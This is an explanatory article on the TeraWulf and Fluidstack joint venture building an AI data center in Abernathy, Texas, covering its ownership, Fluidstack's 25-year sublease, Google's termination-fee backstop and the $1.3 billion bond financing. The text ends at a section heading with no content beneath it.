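# The Abernathy, Texas data center venture of TeraWulf and Fluidstack

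## The companies, the site, its capacity and its owners

The Abernathy data center is an AI computing site in Hale County, in northwest Texas, designed to supply 168 megawatts (MW) to its computers. On October 28, 2025, TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner turning to AI hosting, and Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, announced that they would build it through a joint venture, a company they would own together for this project. Fluidstack would also rent the finished building for 25 years. Google would provide a backstop, a conditional commitment to pay a fee or take over the lease if Fluidstack defaulted. In July 2026, TeraWulf agreed to sell its entire 50.1% stake to a group led by Fluidstack, according to Newsquawk's *TeraWulf (WULF) has entered into a definitive agreement* (2026).

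### TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google

TeraWulf was founded in February 2021, trades on the Nasdaq exchange and is based in Easton, Maryland. Its main site is the Lake Mariner campus in Barker, New York, on the grounds of a retired coal-fired power plant, where operations began in March 2022. TeraWulf's annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K* (2026), describes high-performance computing (HPC) hosting as the company's main source of growth but states that bitcoin mining still brought in most of its revenue. HPC leases accounted for $7.2 million of the company's $50.6 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2025 (TeraWulf, 2025).

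In HPC hosting, the host supplies the building, grid connection, electrical equipment and cooling, and the customer rents the space to run its own AI hardware. Bitcoin miners can offer this because a large mine is mostly a large grid connection with machines attached. New connections have become slower and more expensive to get, as TeraWulf warned its investors, so a company that already has several hundred megawatts at one site is attractive to AI firms. It may also have the right staff. The team at TeraWulf's subsidiary Beowulf Electricity & Data, for example, has more than 30 years' experience running large energy plants.

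Mining machines can't run AI workloads, because their chips perform only the one calculation that bitcoin requires. The old halls are usually unsuitable too, because AI tenants want liquid cooling and redundant power. Miners are still drawn to the business because it offers steadier income. Mining revenue follows the price of bitcoin, and the bitcoin network halves the reward for mining at set intervals, next around April 2028, whereas a lease pays rent for a decade or more. The Block's *TeraWulf posts higher revenue, wider loss in 2025* described TeraWulf's move as part of a wider trend among American miners, and cited MARA Holdings, which lost $1.7 billion in a single quarter and has formed a venture with Starwood Capital Group to develop AI data centers.

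Fluidstack, whose parent, Fluidstack Ltd., has a London address, builds and operates clusters of AI chips for other companies. It can do this in data centers it does not own, acting as an intermediary between a data center's owner and the AI developer that uses it. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025), a notice from Fluidstack's law firm, describes the planned user at Abernathy as "a global hyperscale AI platform developing frontier-scale foundation models" but does not name it.

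Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, lent its credit to the venture by promising to step in if Fluidstack fails. A data center of this size requires heavy borrowing, and lenders expect to be repaid from the rent, so Google's promise makes the loan safer and easier to raise. Google was neither an owner nor the tenant when the venture began.

### The pattern set at Lake Mariner

The three companies had agreed to much the same arrangement in New York two months earlier. On August 13, 2025, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a TeraWulf subsidiary called Akela Data LLC signed two ten-year leases with Fluidstack for more than 200 MW at Lake Mariner, and Google agreed to backstop some of Fluidstack's obligations. In return, TeraWulf gave Google warrants to buy 41,011,803 TeraWulf shares at one cent each, which was close to granting the shares outright.

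Within days of the deal, Fluidstack used an option to take a third building with another 160 MW, and TeraWulf (2025) announced on August 18 that Google would add $1.4 billion to its backstop in return for warrants over 32.5 million more shares. That raised Google's commitment from $1.8 billion to about $3.2 billion, and its prospective holding in TeraWulf from 8% to roughly 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025). Contracted revenue, meaning the total rent expected over the leases' terms before costs and without discounting for time, came to about $6.7 billion over ten years. It would reach about $16 billion if Fluidstack took up every extension, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025).

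Google's support was expensive for TeraWulf, whose balance sheet for September 30, 2025 showed warrant liabilities of about $840 million, up from none at the end of 2024. The liability was around a quarter of the sum Google had promised to cover, and it grows when TeraWulf's share price rises.

Like the Lake Mariner deal, the Abernathy deal included a Fluidstack lease and a Google backstop, this time for about $1.3 billion. Unlike at Lake Mariner, there was no payment in TeraWulf stock. TeraWulf issued no shares or warrants for the Texas deal, according to the press release attached to its *Form 8-K* (2025) of October 28. The landlord at Lake Mariner was TeraWulf's own subsidiary, on TeraWulf's established campus, while the landlord in Texas was a company that Fluidstack partly owned, on land that belonged to neither partner.

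### The site and its capacity

The site is on a tract of about 120 acres beside Interstate 27. The tract belongs to Aligned Data Centers (Abernathy) PropCo, LLC, part of the group of Aligned Data Centers, another data center developer. Aligned leases land there to the project under a ground lease, a long lease that has the tenant put up its own building. These facts come from TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement*, the contract of September 26, 2025 in which the landlord, Fluidstack and Google set out when and how the backstop applies. The project's landlord company is therefore a tenant itself, so the contract calls Fluidstack's lease of the building a data center sublease. Calling the site "TeraWulf's" campus, as even Fluidstack's lawyers did in their notice, is misleading because Aligned owns the land.

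The venture planned a one-story building of about 637,916 square feet, or nearly 15 acres, on the site. Power comes over a 345-kilovolt connection in the territory of Southwestern Public Service, an Xcel Energy utility. The site is in the Southwest Power Pool, a regional grid that runs north through the Great Plains, and outside ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas.

Reports give the building's capacity as either 240 MW or 168 MW. The first is gross capacity, all the power the site can draw, and the second is critical IT load, the power available to the computers. The ratio of critical load to gross capacity is 0.7, which leaves 72 MW for cooling, electrical losses and other uses. Rent and contracts are based on the critical load. TeraWulf's figures give higher ratios in New York. The Fluidstack buildings at Lake Mariner have 378 MW of critical load out of 450 MW (0.84), and a planned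 site at Cayuga has 320 MW out of 400 MW (0.8). Texas's hotter climate may explain some of the difference, or the company may not have counted gross capacity the same way everywhere. Either way, no single ratio reliably converts one figure into the other.

TeraWulf's annual report lists 522 MW of contracted critical IT load for Lake Mariner and Abernathy together. Lake Mariner accounts for 438 MW, so counting all 168 MW at Abernathy would bring the total to 606 MW. The published figure adds up only if TeraWulf counted 50.1% of Abernathy, about 84 MW, in line with its share of the venture.

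### How far the site could grow

In October 2025 the partners presented the 168 MW as a first phase. Their press release said the joint venture had the right to develop later phases at Abernathy, and TeraWulf's slides showed a second phase in 2027 and 2028. On November 10 TeraWulf described a campus "initially designed for 240 MW of capacity with potential site expansion to 600 MW". Since the 240 MW is a gross figure, the 600 MW must be gross as well, and at the same ratio about 420 MW of it would be for computers. In December, when the venture priced the bonds for construction, TeraWulf still said it was possible to expand beyond the initial build.

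This is hard to reconcile with TeraWulf's annual report of February 27, 2026, which described the 168 MW as "representing the full build-out of the site". The report also listed the room for growth at TeraWulf's other locations, up to about 750 MW gross at Lake Mariner and 400 MW gross at Cayuga, but gave no such figure for Abernathy.

The statements would be consistent if "the site" in the annual report means only the land the venture had leased. The September contract lends this reading some support, because it describes the leased premises as "certain premises contained on the Property", which could well be less than the whole 120 acres. The December bond contract also allowed debt to finance "Additional Projects", which are other data centers on property outside the building. But a right to develop later phases does not provide the land, power or tenant they would need.

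The October claims about expansion also had less legal weight than the rest of the announcement. They appeared in the press release and slides, which TeraWulf attached to its filing with a statement that they did not carry the usual liability for filed documents. The body of the filing describes the agreements and does not mention later phases. The partners put 168 MW under contract, and the later, more formal document presents that as the whole project. The 600 MW figure is best read as an ambition that TeraWulf had stopped advertising by February.

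### Who owned the venture and who controlled it

TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) of December 29 sets out the venture's ownership at the end of 2025. TeraWulf owned Big Country Wulf LLC, which held 50.1% of the joint venture, FS CS I LLC. Fluidstack Ltd. held the other 49.9% through its subsidiary Fluidstack CS I Inc. FS CS I LLC owned all of Flash Compute LLC, which issued the bonds, and Flash Compute owned Abernathy Data LLC, the landlord.

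The landlord is FS AB LLC in the September contracts but Abernathy Data LLC in the December bond contract, which describes a lease with the same date and tenant. TeraWulf's year-end list of subsidiaries includes Abernathy Data LLC but not FS AB LLC. The most likely explanation is that the company changed its name.

Fluidstack also owns the tenant, Fluidstack USA III Inc., so it was paying rent to a company it owned almost half of. The agreement with Google requires Fluidstack to enforce the sublease as an arm's-length transaction, as if the two sides were unrelated.

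TeraWulf started with a 50.1% stake in the venture, although the press release and many summaries give 51%. The joint venture agreement required TeraWulf to contribute equity in installments, which would raise its share to as much as 51%. If the venture needed more capital, each partner could contribute in proportion to its holding. TeraWulf had to supply whatever Fluidstack declined to contribute, and the shares would then be adjusted further. TeraWulf's stake does not seem to have risen to 51%. The company reported 50.1% at the end of December 2025 and agreed to sell a 50.1% stake the following July.

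The board held control, so the difference of 0.9 points did not affect it. Under the agreement the partners signed on October 27, 2025, TeraWulf chose three of the initial five managers and Fluidstack chose two. The board decided everything except certain specified matters by majority vote, so TeraWulf could carry ordinary business alone. The extent of its control depended on what those exceptions were. Partners in ventures of this kind commonly require joint consent for the largest decisions, such as a sale or new debt. TeraWulf cautioned investors that it might have less control over strategic decisions at Abernathy because of the joint venture agreement.

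TeraWulf could also lose its majority. Between the second and third anniversaries of the start of operations, Fluidstack could buy 6% to 11% of the venture's total equity from TeraWulf, unless the opening ran more than six months late. Even the minimum purchase would have cut TeraWulf's stake from 51% to 45% and made Fluidstack the majority owner. The press release referred to "majority governance rights" and gave no hint of this.

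### A project older than the partnership

The contracts of September 26, 2025 predate the joint venture agreement by a month, and TeraWulf is not a party to the one that binds Google. In that contract, the landlord's address for notices is in care of Fluidstack Ltd. in London, the same as the tenant's, and copies for both go to Cooley. Zach Alexander signed for both the landlord and Fluidstack. The agreement that TeraWulf joined in October was "amended and restated," so FS CS I LLC had an earlier agreement. TeraWulf's press release also mentions a right to join "the next Fluidstack-led" project, which implies that Fluidstack had led this one.

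Before TeraWulf formally joined the venture, Fluidstack had secured the ground lease, signed the sublease and obtained Google's backing. It probably had its customer too, since the contract with Google refers to an access agreement with users of the site from about the same date. Fluidstack may already have been in talks with TeraWulf, as companies often sign leases while still negotiating with a partner. But the order of events rules out TeraWulf having found a site in Texas and brought Fluidstack to it, which the word "expansion" in TeraWulf's announcements might suggest.

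César Maklary, Fluidstack's co-founder and president, credited TeraWulf with "exceptional operational discipline, energy expertise, and development scale". TeraWulf's history makes the energy expertise credible, but its record in AI buildings was short. At the end of 2025 it had 18 MW of critical IT load in place at Lake Mariner, about a ninth of what Abernathy required.

The evidence for TeraWulf's financial contribution is much firmer. The joint venture agreement obliged TeraWulf to contribute equity and to cover any shortfall that Fluidstack left. In the autumn of 2025, TeraWulf sold $1.025 billion of convertible notes, debt that holders can exchange for shares, partly to pay for its contribution. When the venture issued its own bonds in December, TeraWulf listed earlier equity among the funds available for construction, and that equity had come from its own side. TeraWulf had access to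 investors who would supply the equity that Fluidstack's project needed.

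## The lease and Google's backstop

The return on that equity depends on Fluidstack's 25-year data center sublease. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*, a notice from TeraWulf's law firm, gives the contracted revenue as $9.5 billion. The rent rises every year, but TeraWulf (2026) gave no rate for the "annual escalators" mentioned in its yearly results. The forecast in TeraWulf's *Flash Compute Investor Presentation* (2025), slides for bond buyers, has rent rising from $264 million in 2027 to $297 million in 2031, or about 3% a year.

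The lease may not run for the full 25 years, because accounts of the deal mention "options for term contraction", which would allow it to be shortened. The recognition agreement that TeraWulf filed does not show who holds these options or when they begin, because the schedule meant to contain the sublease is blank. If Fluidstack holds them, using them would leave the venture with less than the full $9.5 billion.

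### Fluidstack's customer

Fluidstack's lawyers at Cooley described its customer without naming it, in terms that would fit several large AI companies. TeraWulf's *7.250% Senior Secured Notes Due 2030 Indenture* (2025), the contract for the venture's bonds, calls it only the "Downstream Customer", and the recognition agreement does not name it either.

They do indicate that one company will use nearly the whole building. The bond contract defines the customer in the singular, and the recognition agreement gives special protections to any Fluidstack customer that needs at least 160 MW. Even at the site's gross capacity of 240 MW, only one customer of that size could fit.

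The recognition agreement also has rules for equipment in the building that Google owns or buys from others. Those rules would make sense if the customer used Google's chips, but they would also suit a company that might have to take over the site. They are therefore weak evidence of who the customer is.

### What $9.5 billion amounts to

The $9.5 billion averages $380 million a year over 25 years, or about $2.3 million a year per megawatt of critical IT load. TeraWulf's 50.1% share came to about $4.8 billion. TeraWulf evidently counted only that share in the $12.8 billion of contracted revenue it reported for the whole company. Adding the full $9.5 billion to the $6.7 billion from Fluidstack's leases at Lake Mariner would give $16.2 billion, more than the reported total.

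The yearly average is well above Fluidstack's starting rent. A rent of $264 million growing by 3% a year adds up to about $9.6 billion over 25 years, so the forecast fits the announced total. The rent does not pass $380 million until the fourteenth year, and it reaches about $537 million in the last. The first ten years bring in only about $3.0 billion. Discounted at 7.25%, the interest rate on the venture's bonds, all 25 years of rent are worth about $4 billion at the start of the lease.

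The Lake Mariner leases run for ten years. Cooley gave a total of $6.7 billion for just over 360 MW there, or about $1.86 million per megawatt a year. Abernathy would bring in slightly less over its first ten years, about $1.80 million per megawatt a year. Its average over the full lease is $2.26 million, 22% higher than Lake Mariner's, mainly because the lease includes 15 more years of rent increases.

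Most of the rent goes to costs and lenders. TeraWulf's forecast for bond buyers gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 2027 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from Fluidstack | 264 | 297 |
| Operations, property tax and insurance | −43 | −46 |
| Rent for the land | −39 | −44 |
| Interest | −95 | −64 |
| Scheduled repayment of debt | −75 | −85 |
| Operating fee | −3 | −3 |
| Cash left over | 10 | 55 |

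The 2027 column is off by one because of rounding. The venture must also offer half of the leftover cash to bondholders as early repayment, so the owners could count on only about $5 million of the $264 million in rent in 2027. From the start of the lease to the end of 2031, they could count on about $81 million of nearly $1.5 billion in rent. The forecast assumed 8% interest on $1.275 billion of debt. The venture actually borrowed $1.3 billion at 7.25%, which initially costs about the same per year.

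The leftover cash also differs from profit. Repaying debt uses cash but increases the owners' share of the building's value, so accountants do not treat it as an expense. They do deduct the building's loss of value as it ages, and TeraWulf put the building's cost at $1.36 billion.

In its 2025 accounts, TeraWulf reported a $446 million investment in the venture on one line of the balance sheet and its share of the venture's loss on one line of the income statement. Under that method, TeraWulf would not have reported the rent as its own revenue. The $4.8 billion it advertised as contracted revenue would have reached its accounts only as a share of any profit the venture made.

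### From default to Google's decision

All of this rent depends on Fluidstack, so the recognition agreement requires Fluidstack and the landlord to tell Google at once about any late payment, even if Fluidstack still has time to pay. Google may then prevent a default by paying on Fluidstack's behalf, but it has no duty to do so at this stage. If it chooses to pay, it must say so within 15 days of the default notice and pay within 30 days of receiving a correct invoice.

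If nobody pays, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Fluidstack becomes insolvent, or its failure to pay rent becomes a formal default under the sublease. Either event is a trigger, and the landlord must notify Google immediately.
2. The landlord and Google have 90 days to agree on a new tenant. The new tenant would take over Fluidstack's place in the recognition agreement as well as the sublease, so Google would then be backing that company.
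3. If they cannot agree, the landlord notifies Google, which has 30 days to verify the default and make its choice. It can take over the lease, or let the lease end and pay the termination fee.
4. If Google takes over, it has 15 days to sign the transfer. If it chooses the fee, the landlord has 45 days to send an invoice and Google has 15 days to pay it.

The fee could therefore arrive about six months after the trigger. If the 90-day search fails, Google owes rent for those 90 days at the lower of Fluidstack's rate and the reduced rate set for Google. At Fluidstack's 2027 rate, that would be about $65 million. It is unclear whether Google would owe this on top of the termination fee, because another clause caps its total liability at the fee if it lets the lease end.

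Google can choose the fee only if the trigger comes after the first six years of the lease, or if the equipment in the building can draw less than half of a set figure called the Baseline Capacity. Otherwise it must take over the lease. If Google stays silent, the contract treats it as having chosen the fee if the fee is available, and the takeover if not.

The filed version leaves the Baseline Capacity blank. If it equals the critical IT load of 168 MW, the threshold is 84 MW. The test measures the power that installed machines could draw, so it includes machines that are switched off but not those the customer has removed. Because the clause sets no date for the measurement, a customer that removed its equipment during the 120 days of searching and verification might give Google the option of paying the fee instead of becoming the tenant, which would be bad for the landlord.

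### Taking over the lease

After a takeover, Google replaces Fluidstack as the tenant for the rest of the term and pays the overdue rent. The transfer counts as signed after 15 days even if Google has not signed it. Google is responsible for Fluidstack's earlier breaches only if they concern payment. If a customer needing at least 160 MW still has property in the building, Google must offer that customer up to 12 months of continued access on commercially reasonable terms.

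Google also gets a reduced rent and a right to end the lease early, neither of which Fluidstack has. The schedule that should give the size of the discount and the exit date, the most important missing numbers in the contract, is blank in the filed version. The takeover would protect the landlord well if Google could not leave for 15 years, but if it could leave after two, the landlord would soon have to look for another tenant.

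If Fluidstack has missed rent but is not insolvent, Google can put off its decision. It must then pay everything Fluidstack owes and keep paying whatever Fluidstack misses, while the landlord pursues Fluidstack for the money and passes on to Google what it recovers. The arrangement ends if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, if Google stops paying or if Google chooses to end it, and Google must then decide between its remaining options. If Fluidstack catches up, the lease continues. Waiting would suit Google if it expected Fluidstack's trouble to be brief, but waiting alone would not get Google past the six-year limit, which depends on when the default occurred.

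### Paying the termination fee

The maximum fee starts at $1.3 billion and falls from the day the lease begins. The filed contract also leaves the schedule of maximum fees blank, but TeraWulf's slides list the figures, assuming the lease starts on September 30, 2026. The maximum is $1.175 billion at the end of 2027, $1.071 billion at the end of 2028 and $742 million at the end of 2031. According to the slides, Google would pay the scheduled amount or the outstanding debt, whichever is lower. The money would go first to rent on the land and then to bondholders.

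Once Google has paid the fee, it has no further obligations under the lease, and the landlord releases Fluidstack from the remaining rent. Google can also claim a share of the landlord company equal to the fee divided by the total cost of the project, including land, construction, equipment and financing.

TeraWulf assumed $450 million of equity and $1.275 billion of bonds in its slides. If the project cost $1.725 billion, a fee of $1.071 billion would entitle Google to about 62% of the landlord. TeraWulf's 50.1% of the venture would then have amounted to about 19% of the landlord.

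### Four possible defaults

If Fluidstack became insolvent in the third year, with the halls full of working machines, Google would have to take over the lease, and because of the insolvency it could not delay the decision. Google would become the tenant about four and a half months after the trigger, and the customer could stay for a time. The landlord would have a much stronger tenant, but at a lower rent and with the risk of an early exit.

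If the halls are mostly empty at that point, Google can choose between the fee and the takeover. The fee would be at most about $1.0 to $1.1 billion, depending on the month, or about an eighth of the roughly $8.7 billion of rent still to come. If Google paid it, the landlord would have an empty building to rent out again. Halls are most likely to be empty when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when a new tenant would be hardest to find. Google might still prefer the takeover if it wanted the capacity for itself.

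A missed payment in the eighth year would give Google the most options. It could pay the arrears before they became a default, put off its decision, take over the lease or pay the fee, regardless of how full the building was. The slides give no maximum fee beyond 2031, but if the maximum kept falling at the same pace, it would be between about $410 million and $535 million by the eighth year, less than two years' rent. The fee could be lower if the venture had paid off most of its debt.

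The landlord has much less protection if Fluidstack keeps paying but breaks another term of the lease, such as a rule on how it may use the building. The landlord must give Google at least 30 days' notice before ending the lease, and the two then look for a new tenant. If they find none, Google may take over but does not have to, and it owes no fee. Ending the lease over such a breach could leave the landlord without both its tenant and Google's backstop, so it would have good reason to settle the dispute and keep collecting rent.

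### Why the backstop is not a full guarantee

The $1.3 billion maximum fee is about 14% of the contracted revenue. Under a full guarantee of the lease, Google would instead owe whatever Fluidstack failed to pay for 25 years. The fee equals the amount of the venture's bonds, which fits Paul, Weiss' description of the backstop as support for "project-related debt financing". Lenders have a good chance of getting their money back if Fluidstack fails, but the owners have no similar protection for the $450 million of equity or the profits they hoped to make.

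Google could still pay more than $1.3 billion, because that limit applies only if it lets the lease end. If it has to take over the lease in the early years, it owes rent until it can leave, and that rent could exceed the fee, depending on the blank schedule. Google would get the use of a data center in return.

The backstop probably gave lenders no cash protection during construction. The recognition agreement took effect in September 2025 and its insolvency trigger has no start date, but lenders rely on a separate financial support agreement, under which Google must pay the fee into a dedicated account. The bond contract describes this support agreement as one Google must provide "upon the occurrence of the Commencement Date", the day the lease begins. Elsewhere the contract defines the agreement as dated December 29, 2025, which is not entirely consistent, but the slides also show the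 fee starting when the lease does.

Google was paid in warrants to buy 7,786,250 Fluidstack shares, rather than in TeraWulf warrants like those for Lake Mariner. The warrant agreement was signed on the same day as the sublease. Google pledged the Fluidstack warrants to the bondholders as security until the lease began.

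## How construction was financed

The venture funded construction through project finance, in which the owners set up a company that holds only the project and borrows against its expected contract income. If the project fails, lenders can seize its assets but cannot make the owners repay the debt. At Abernathy, the borrower was Flash Compute LLC, and the income was Fluidstack's rent under the data center sublease.

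Flash Compute's *Indenture* (2025), the contract for the bonds, limits Flash Compute and its landlord subsidiary to this data center and any later ones they build. The two companies must keep their money separate from their owners' money. The landlord guarantees the bonds, but TeraWulf, Fluidstack and their joint venture company, FS CS I LLC, do not. Bondholders have first claim on the building, the lease and the shares of Flash Compute and the landlord.

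### The terms of the notes

On December 29, 2025, Flash Compute issued $1.3 billion of senior secured notes at face value, paying 7.25% interest. Cahill (2025), the law firm for the banks that sold the notes, described the sale as a Rule 144A offering, which is open to large institutions and does not require public registration. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025) had reported a planned amount of $1.28 billion.

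Interest is about $94 million a year at first, payable every June 30 and December 31. Flash Compute starts repaying principal only when Fluidstack's lease begins, which can't happen until the building is finished. It owes $21 million for the first three months of the lease, $86 million for the following year and slightly more each year after that. The remaining balance is due on December 31, 2030.

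### Where the money came from and where it went

The notes and TeraWulf's equity together provided $1.75 billion, or $10.4 million per megawatt of critical IT load. About a fifth of that was never available for ordinary construction bills:

| | $ million | $ million per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,300 | 7.7 |
| TeraWulf's cash | 450 | 2.7 |
| **Total raised** | **1,750** | **10.4** |
| Reserve for interest and first repayments | 149 | 0.9 |
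| Cash collateral for the land lease | 75 | 0.4 |
| Costs of issuing the notes | 26 | 0.2 |
| Account behind the completion guarantee | 100 | 0.6 |
| **Left for construction** | **1,400** | **8.3** |

The $75 million of collateral secures a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the landowner, Aligned, if the venture does not. The collateral equals nearly two years of land rent.

TeraWulf seems to have been the only partner that put in cash. Flash Compute's *Consolidated Balance Sheet* for the end of 2025 shows $798.2 million of contributions, but only $350 million of that was cash. The other $448.2 million exactly matches an asset called "deferred charges". TeraWulf's remaining $100 million evidently stayed in FS CS I to back the completion guarantee. That would bring its total to $450 million, which is consistent with TeraWulf (2026) valuing its stake at $446.0 million at year-end,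 after deducting its share of the venture's first losses.

TeraWulf's $450 million in cash is exactly 50.1% of the sum of that cash and the $448.2 million, so the partners appear to have valued Fluidstack's 49.9% at the same rate TeraWulf paid for its 50.1%. Fluidstack contributed the project itself, with its land lease, its tenant and Google's backstop, which Fluidstack had paid for in warrants. The deferred charges probably represent the backstop.

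TeraWulf estimated that the building would cost $1.36 billion, or $8.1 million per megawatt. That is close to the $8.6 million per megawatt on which it based its October 2025 financing at Lake Mariner, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining*. The higher figure of $10.4 million per megawatt includes reserves and fees, so it does not show that Abernathy was expensive to build.

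Flash Compute received all the borrowed money at once and had to pay interest on it while most of it was unspent. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded $24.5 million of interest expense and earned $11.9 million on its cash, according to Flash Compute's *Consolidated Balance Sheets*. By the end of March it had spent $372 million on the building and its equipment and had $1.04 billion of unrestricted cash. If the $1.36 billion estimate was correct, it had about $990 million left to pay.

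### How rent reaches lenders and owners

Flash Compute must try to have Fluidstack's customer pay the money for the rent into a locked account, from which it can go only to the landlord or, after a default on the notes, to the bondholders' agent. This would keep Fluidstack from spending the money on something else. The landlord then pays its bills in a fixed order:

1. Running costs and rent for the land
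2. Interest and scheduled repayments on the notes
3. The operating fee
4. Other permitted uses, including the early repayment offers to bondholders and payments to the owners

The final repayment schedule is faster than the one in TeraWulf's slides, which had $75 million of principal due in 2027. If the lease had started on September 30, 2026, as TeraWulf assumed, Flash Compute would owe about $86 million of principal and $91 million of interest in 2027. Together, these payments are $7 million more than TeraWulf forecast and would cut that year's leftover cash from $10 million to about $3 million.

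### Who bears the construction risk

Under the completion guarantee, FS CS I must give Flash Compute up to $100 million if the notes and other available funds are not enough to finish the building. The money is held in a locked account. TeraWulf specified that the completion guarantee "is not a guarantee of the notes", so bondholders cannot use it to demand repayment from FS CS I. Once the building is complete, FS CS I can pay whatever remains to the owners.

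With the guarantee, the venture had about $1.5 billion for a building expected to cost $1.36 billion, a cushion of around 10%. The Block reported that estimated costs at Lake Mariner had risen by $0.5 million per megawatt, to $9.1 million. The same increase at Abernathy would add $84 million, which the cushion could cover. But at $10 million per megawatt, the top of TeraWulf's range for Lake Mariner, the building would cost $1.68 billion, $180 million more than the venture had. Bondholders could not force the owners to pay the difference. TeraWulf had promised Fluidstack that it would cover shortfalls, and it would have had good reason to, since it could otherwise lose $450 million in an unfinished building.

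The builder, Hypertec Construction LBB, LLC, was also supposed to provide surety bonds, under which an insurer pays if a builder fails to do the work or pay its suppliers. The indenture sets the total at $1,203,345,600, which is probably the price of the building contract. Hypertec had not provided the full amount when the notes were issued. The landlord had to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to get the rest by January 31, 2026, but could take longer if it kept trying. If TeraWulf took over as builder, the requirement would count as met without further bonds. Bondholders would then depend on TeraWulf to do the work, with no insurer behind it.

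The indenture does not list missing a completion date as a default, so bondholders could not demand repayment solely because the building was late. Each month of delay would cost the venture about $8 million in interest while it collected no rent. The $149 million reserve was enough for three interest payments, the last in June 2027. In May 2026 TeraWulf (2026) was aiming for delivery in the fourth quarter. A much longer delay could endanger the sublease, and losing it would be a default. The owners' equity would absorb losses first, but lenders would also be exposed because Google's fee is not available until the lease starts.

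### How much debt Google's fee would repay

If Google ends the lease and pays the termination fee, Flash Compute must use the money to redeem notes at face value plus interest. It must first pay any overdue land rent and all land rent due until ten years after that rent began.

This could take a large part of the fee. If the lease and the land rent both started on September 30, 2026, and Google paid at the end of 2028, the fee would be at most $1.071 billion. Google could pay then only if the halls were less than half full. The remaining land rent would be roughly $360 million if it rose 3% a year, as in TeraWulf's forecast. That would leave about $710 million for $1.105 billion of notes, or 64 cents on the dollar.

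Bondholders would still have the reserve account and their claim on the building, with the rent on its land paid until 2036. They would need a new tenant or a buyer to recover the rest.

### Why the notes were junk bonds

When it announced the sale, TeraWulf said the project had "investment-grade credit support". Bloomberg called the notes junk bonds, also known as high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the risk of default is higher. Both descriptions can be correct, because Google has strong credit but gave these lenders only limited protection.

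The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) divided recent data center bonds into three groups. Bonds in the first have ratings that follow the tenant's. Those in the second are investment grade but rated lower because of structural risks. Those in the third are high yield because support from a hyperscaler, a giant cloud company such as Google, "is deferred or absent". Abernathy fits the third group because Google's support starts only when the lease does. The land rent and the large final repayment add to the risk even after the lease starts.

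Similar bonds suggest construction risk mattered a lot. Cipher Mining, another bitcoin miner with Fluidstack as a tenant, offered $1.4 billion of notes at 7.125% in November 2025 for a data center in Texas. The rating agency Fitch rated the notes BB-, three steps below investment grade, because of "elevated completion risk", according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025).

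Another Google-backed venture borrowed more cheaply in April 2026. Meridian Arc HoldCo sold $5.7 billion of five-year notes at 6.25% to build two data centers in Indiana that Fluidstack leases. Investors placed $19 billion of orders, according to Rallies' *Alphabet-Backed $5.7B Junk Bond Sale Draws $19B Orders*. One percentage point of interest on Abernathy's $1.3 billion of debt is $13 million a year, more than the owners' expected cash in 2027.

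A general fall in interest rates does not easily explain the difference. In the same month, Edged Compute, a data center developer, issued $1.3 billion of notes at 7.5%, according to Davis Polk's *Edged Compute $1.3 billion notes offering*. Meridian Arc's notes may have been easier to trade because the issue was so large, or Google may have given stronger support. Meridian Arc's lower rate shows that "Google-backed" bonds can carry considerably different interest rates, even when they are all high yield and Fluidstack is the tenant.

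Flash Compute could not easily refinance at the lower rate. Redeeming the notes before the end of 2027 requires a payment that compensates holders for lost interest. On December 31, 2027, the redemption price falls to 103.625% of face value, so redeeming all the notes would cost about $43 million more than their face value. Borrowing at a rate one percentage point lower would save only about $32 million by the end of 2030.

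### The refinancing due in 2030

The lease lasts 25 years and the notes last five, so rent cannot repay all the debt before the notes come due. If the lease started on September 30, 2026, scheduled repayments would total $380 million by the end of 2030, leaving $920 million. A start three months later would leave about $944 million. Early repayments from spare cash would reduce the balance only slightly. Flash Compute will have to repay the rest with a new loan or money from its owners.

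The rent should support a new loan if Fluidstack is still paying. TeraWulf forecasts that $204 million will remain in 2031 after running costs, land rent and the operating fee. Repaying $920 million in equal installments over 20 years would take about $89 million a year at 7.25% interest, or $108 million at 10%.

Google's support will be weaker by then. From the autumn of 2032, less than two years after the notes mature, Google could choose to pay the termination fee even if the building were full. The maximum fee also falls to $742 million by the end of 2031. Lenders who wanted the fee to cover their whole loan would probably offer less than $920 million, and the owners would have to make up the difference.

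The market for new loans could also be crowded or closed. Octus, a credit research firm, reported that AI cloud companies and data center operators rated below investment grade had $125 billion of debt by the end of June 2026. Cipher's notes also mature in 2030, and Edged's and Meridian Arc's in 2031, so several similar borrowers will need new loans at about the same time. Octus also reported that a proposed bond called Elk Grove was withdrawn because of weak demand. A slump in AI computing would be especially dangerous because it could simultaneously weaken Fluidstack and drive away new lenders.

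### Whether TeraWulf's exit triggers repayment

The indenture requires Flash Compute to offer to buy back the notes at 101% of face value plus interest if an outsider gains more than 50% of the votes in FS CS I. If every holder accepted before repayments began, the buyback would cost $1.313 billion.

For this clause, the indenture lists TeraWulf's and Fluidstack's holding companies, and any company they control or that is under common control with them, as "Permitted Holders". Fluidstack could therefore buy TeraWulf's whole 50.1% without triggering the offer. Signing the agreement does not count as a change of control either, because the ownership test applies only when a sale closes.

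On July 6, however, TeraWulf (2026) announced that the buyer was "an investor group led by its joint venture partner, Fluidstack". If an outside investor took the entire 50.1% through a company that Fluidstack did not control, it would exceed the 50% threshold by 0.1 percentage points. Fluidstack could avoid this by taking a small part of the stake itself, so that no outsider held more than half. The indenture also allows the partners to place FS CS I under a new parent company, as long as no outsider owns more than half of FS CS I through it. The sale therefore probably does not trigger the offer.

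Even if it did, few bondholders might accept. If investors would buy comparable notes at Meridian Arc's 6.25%, the 7.25% notes would be worth more than 101% of face value, so bondholders would do better to keep them.

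## Construction, TeraWulf's exit and its expansion beyond New York

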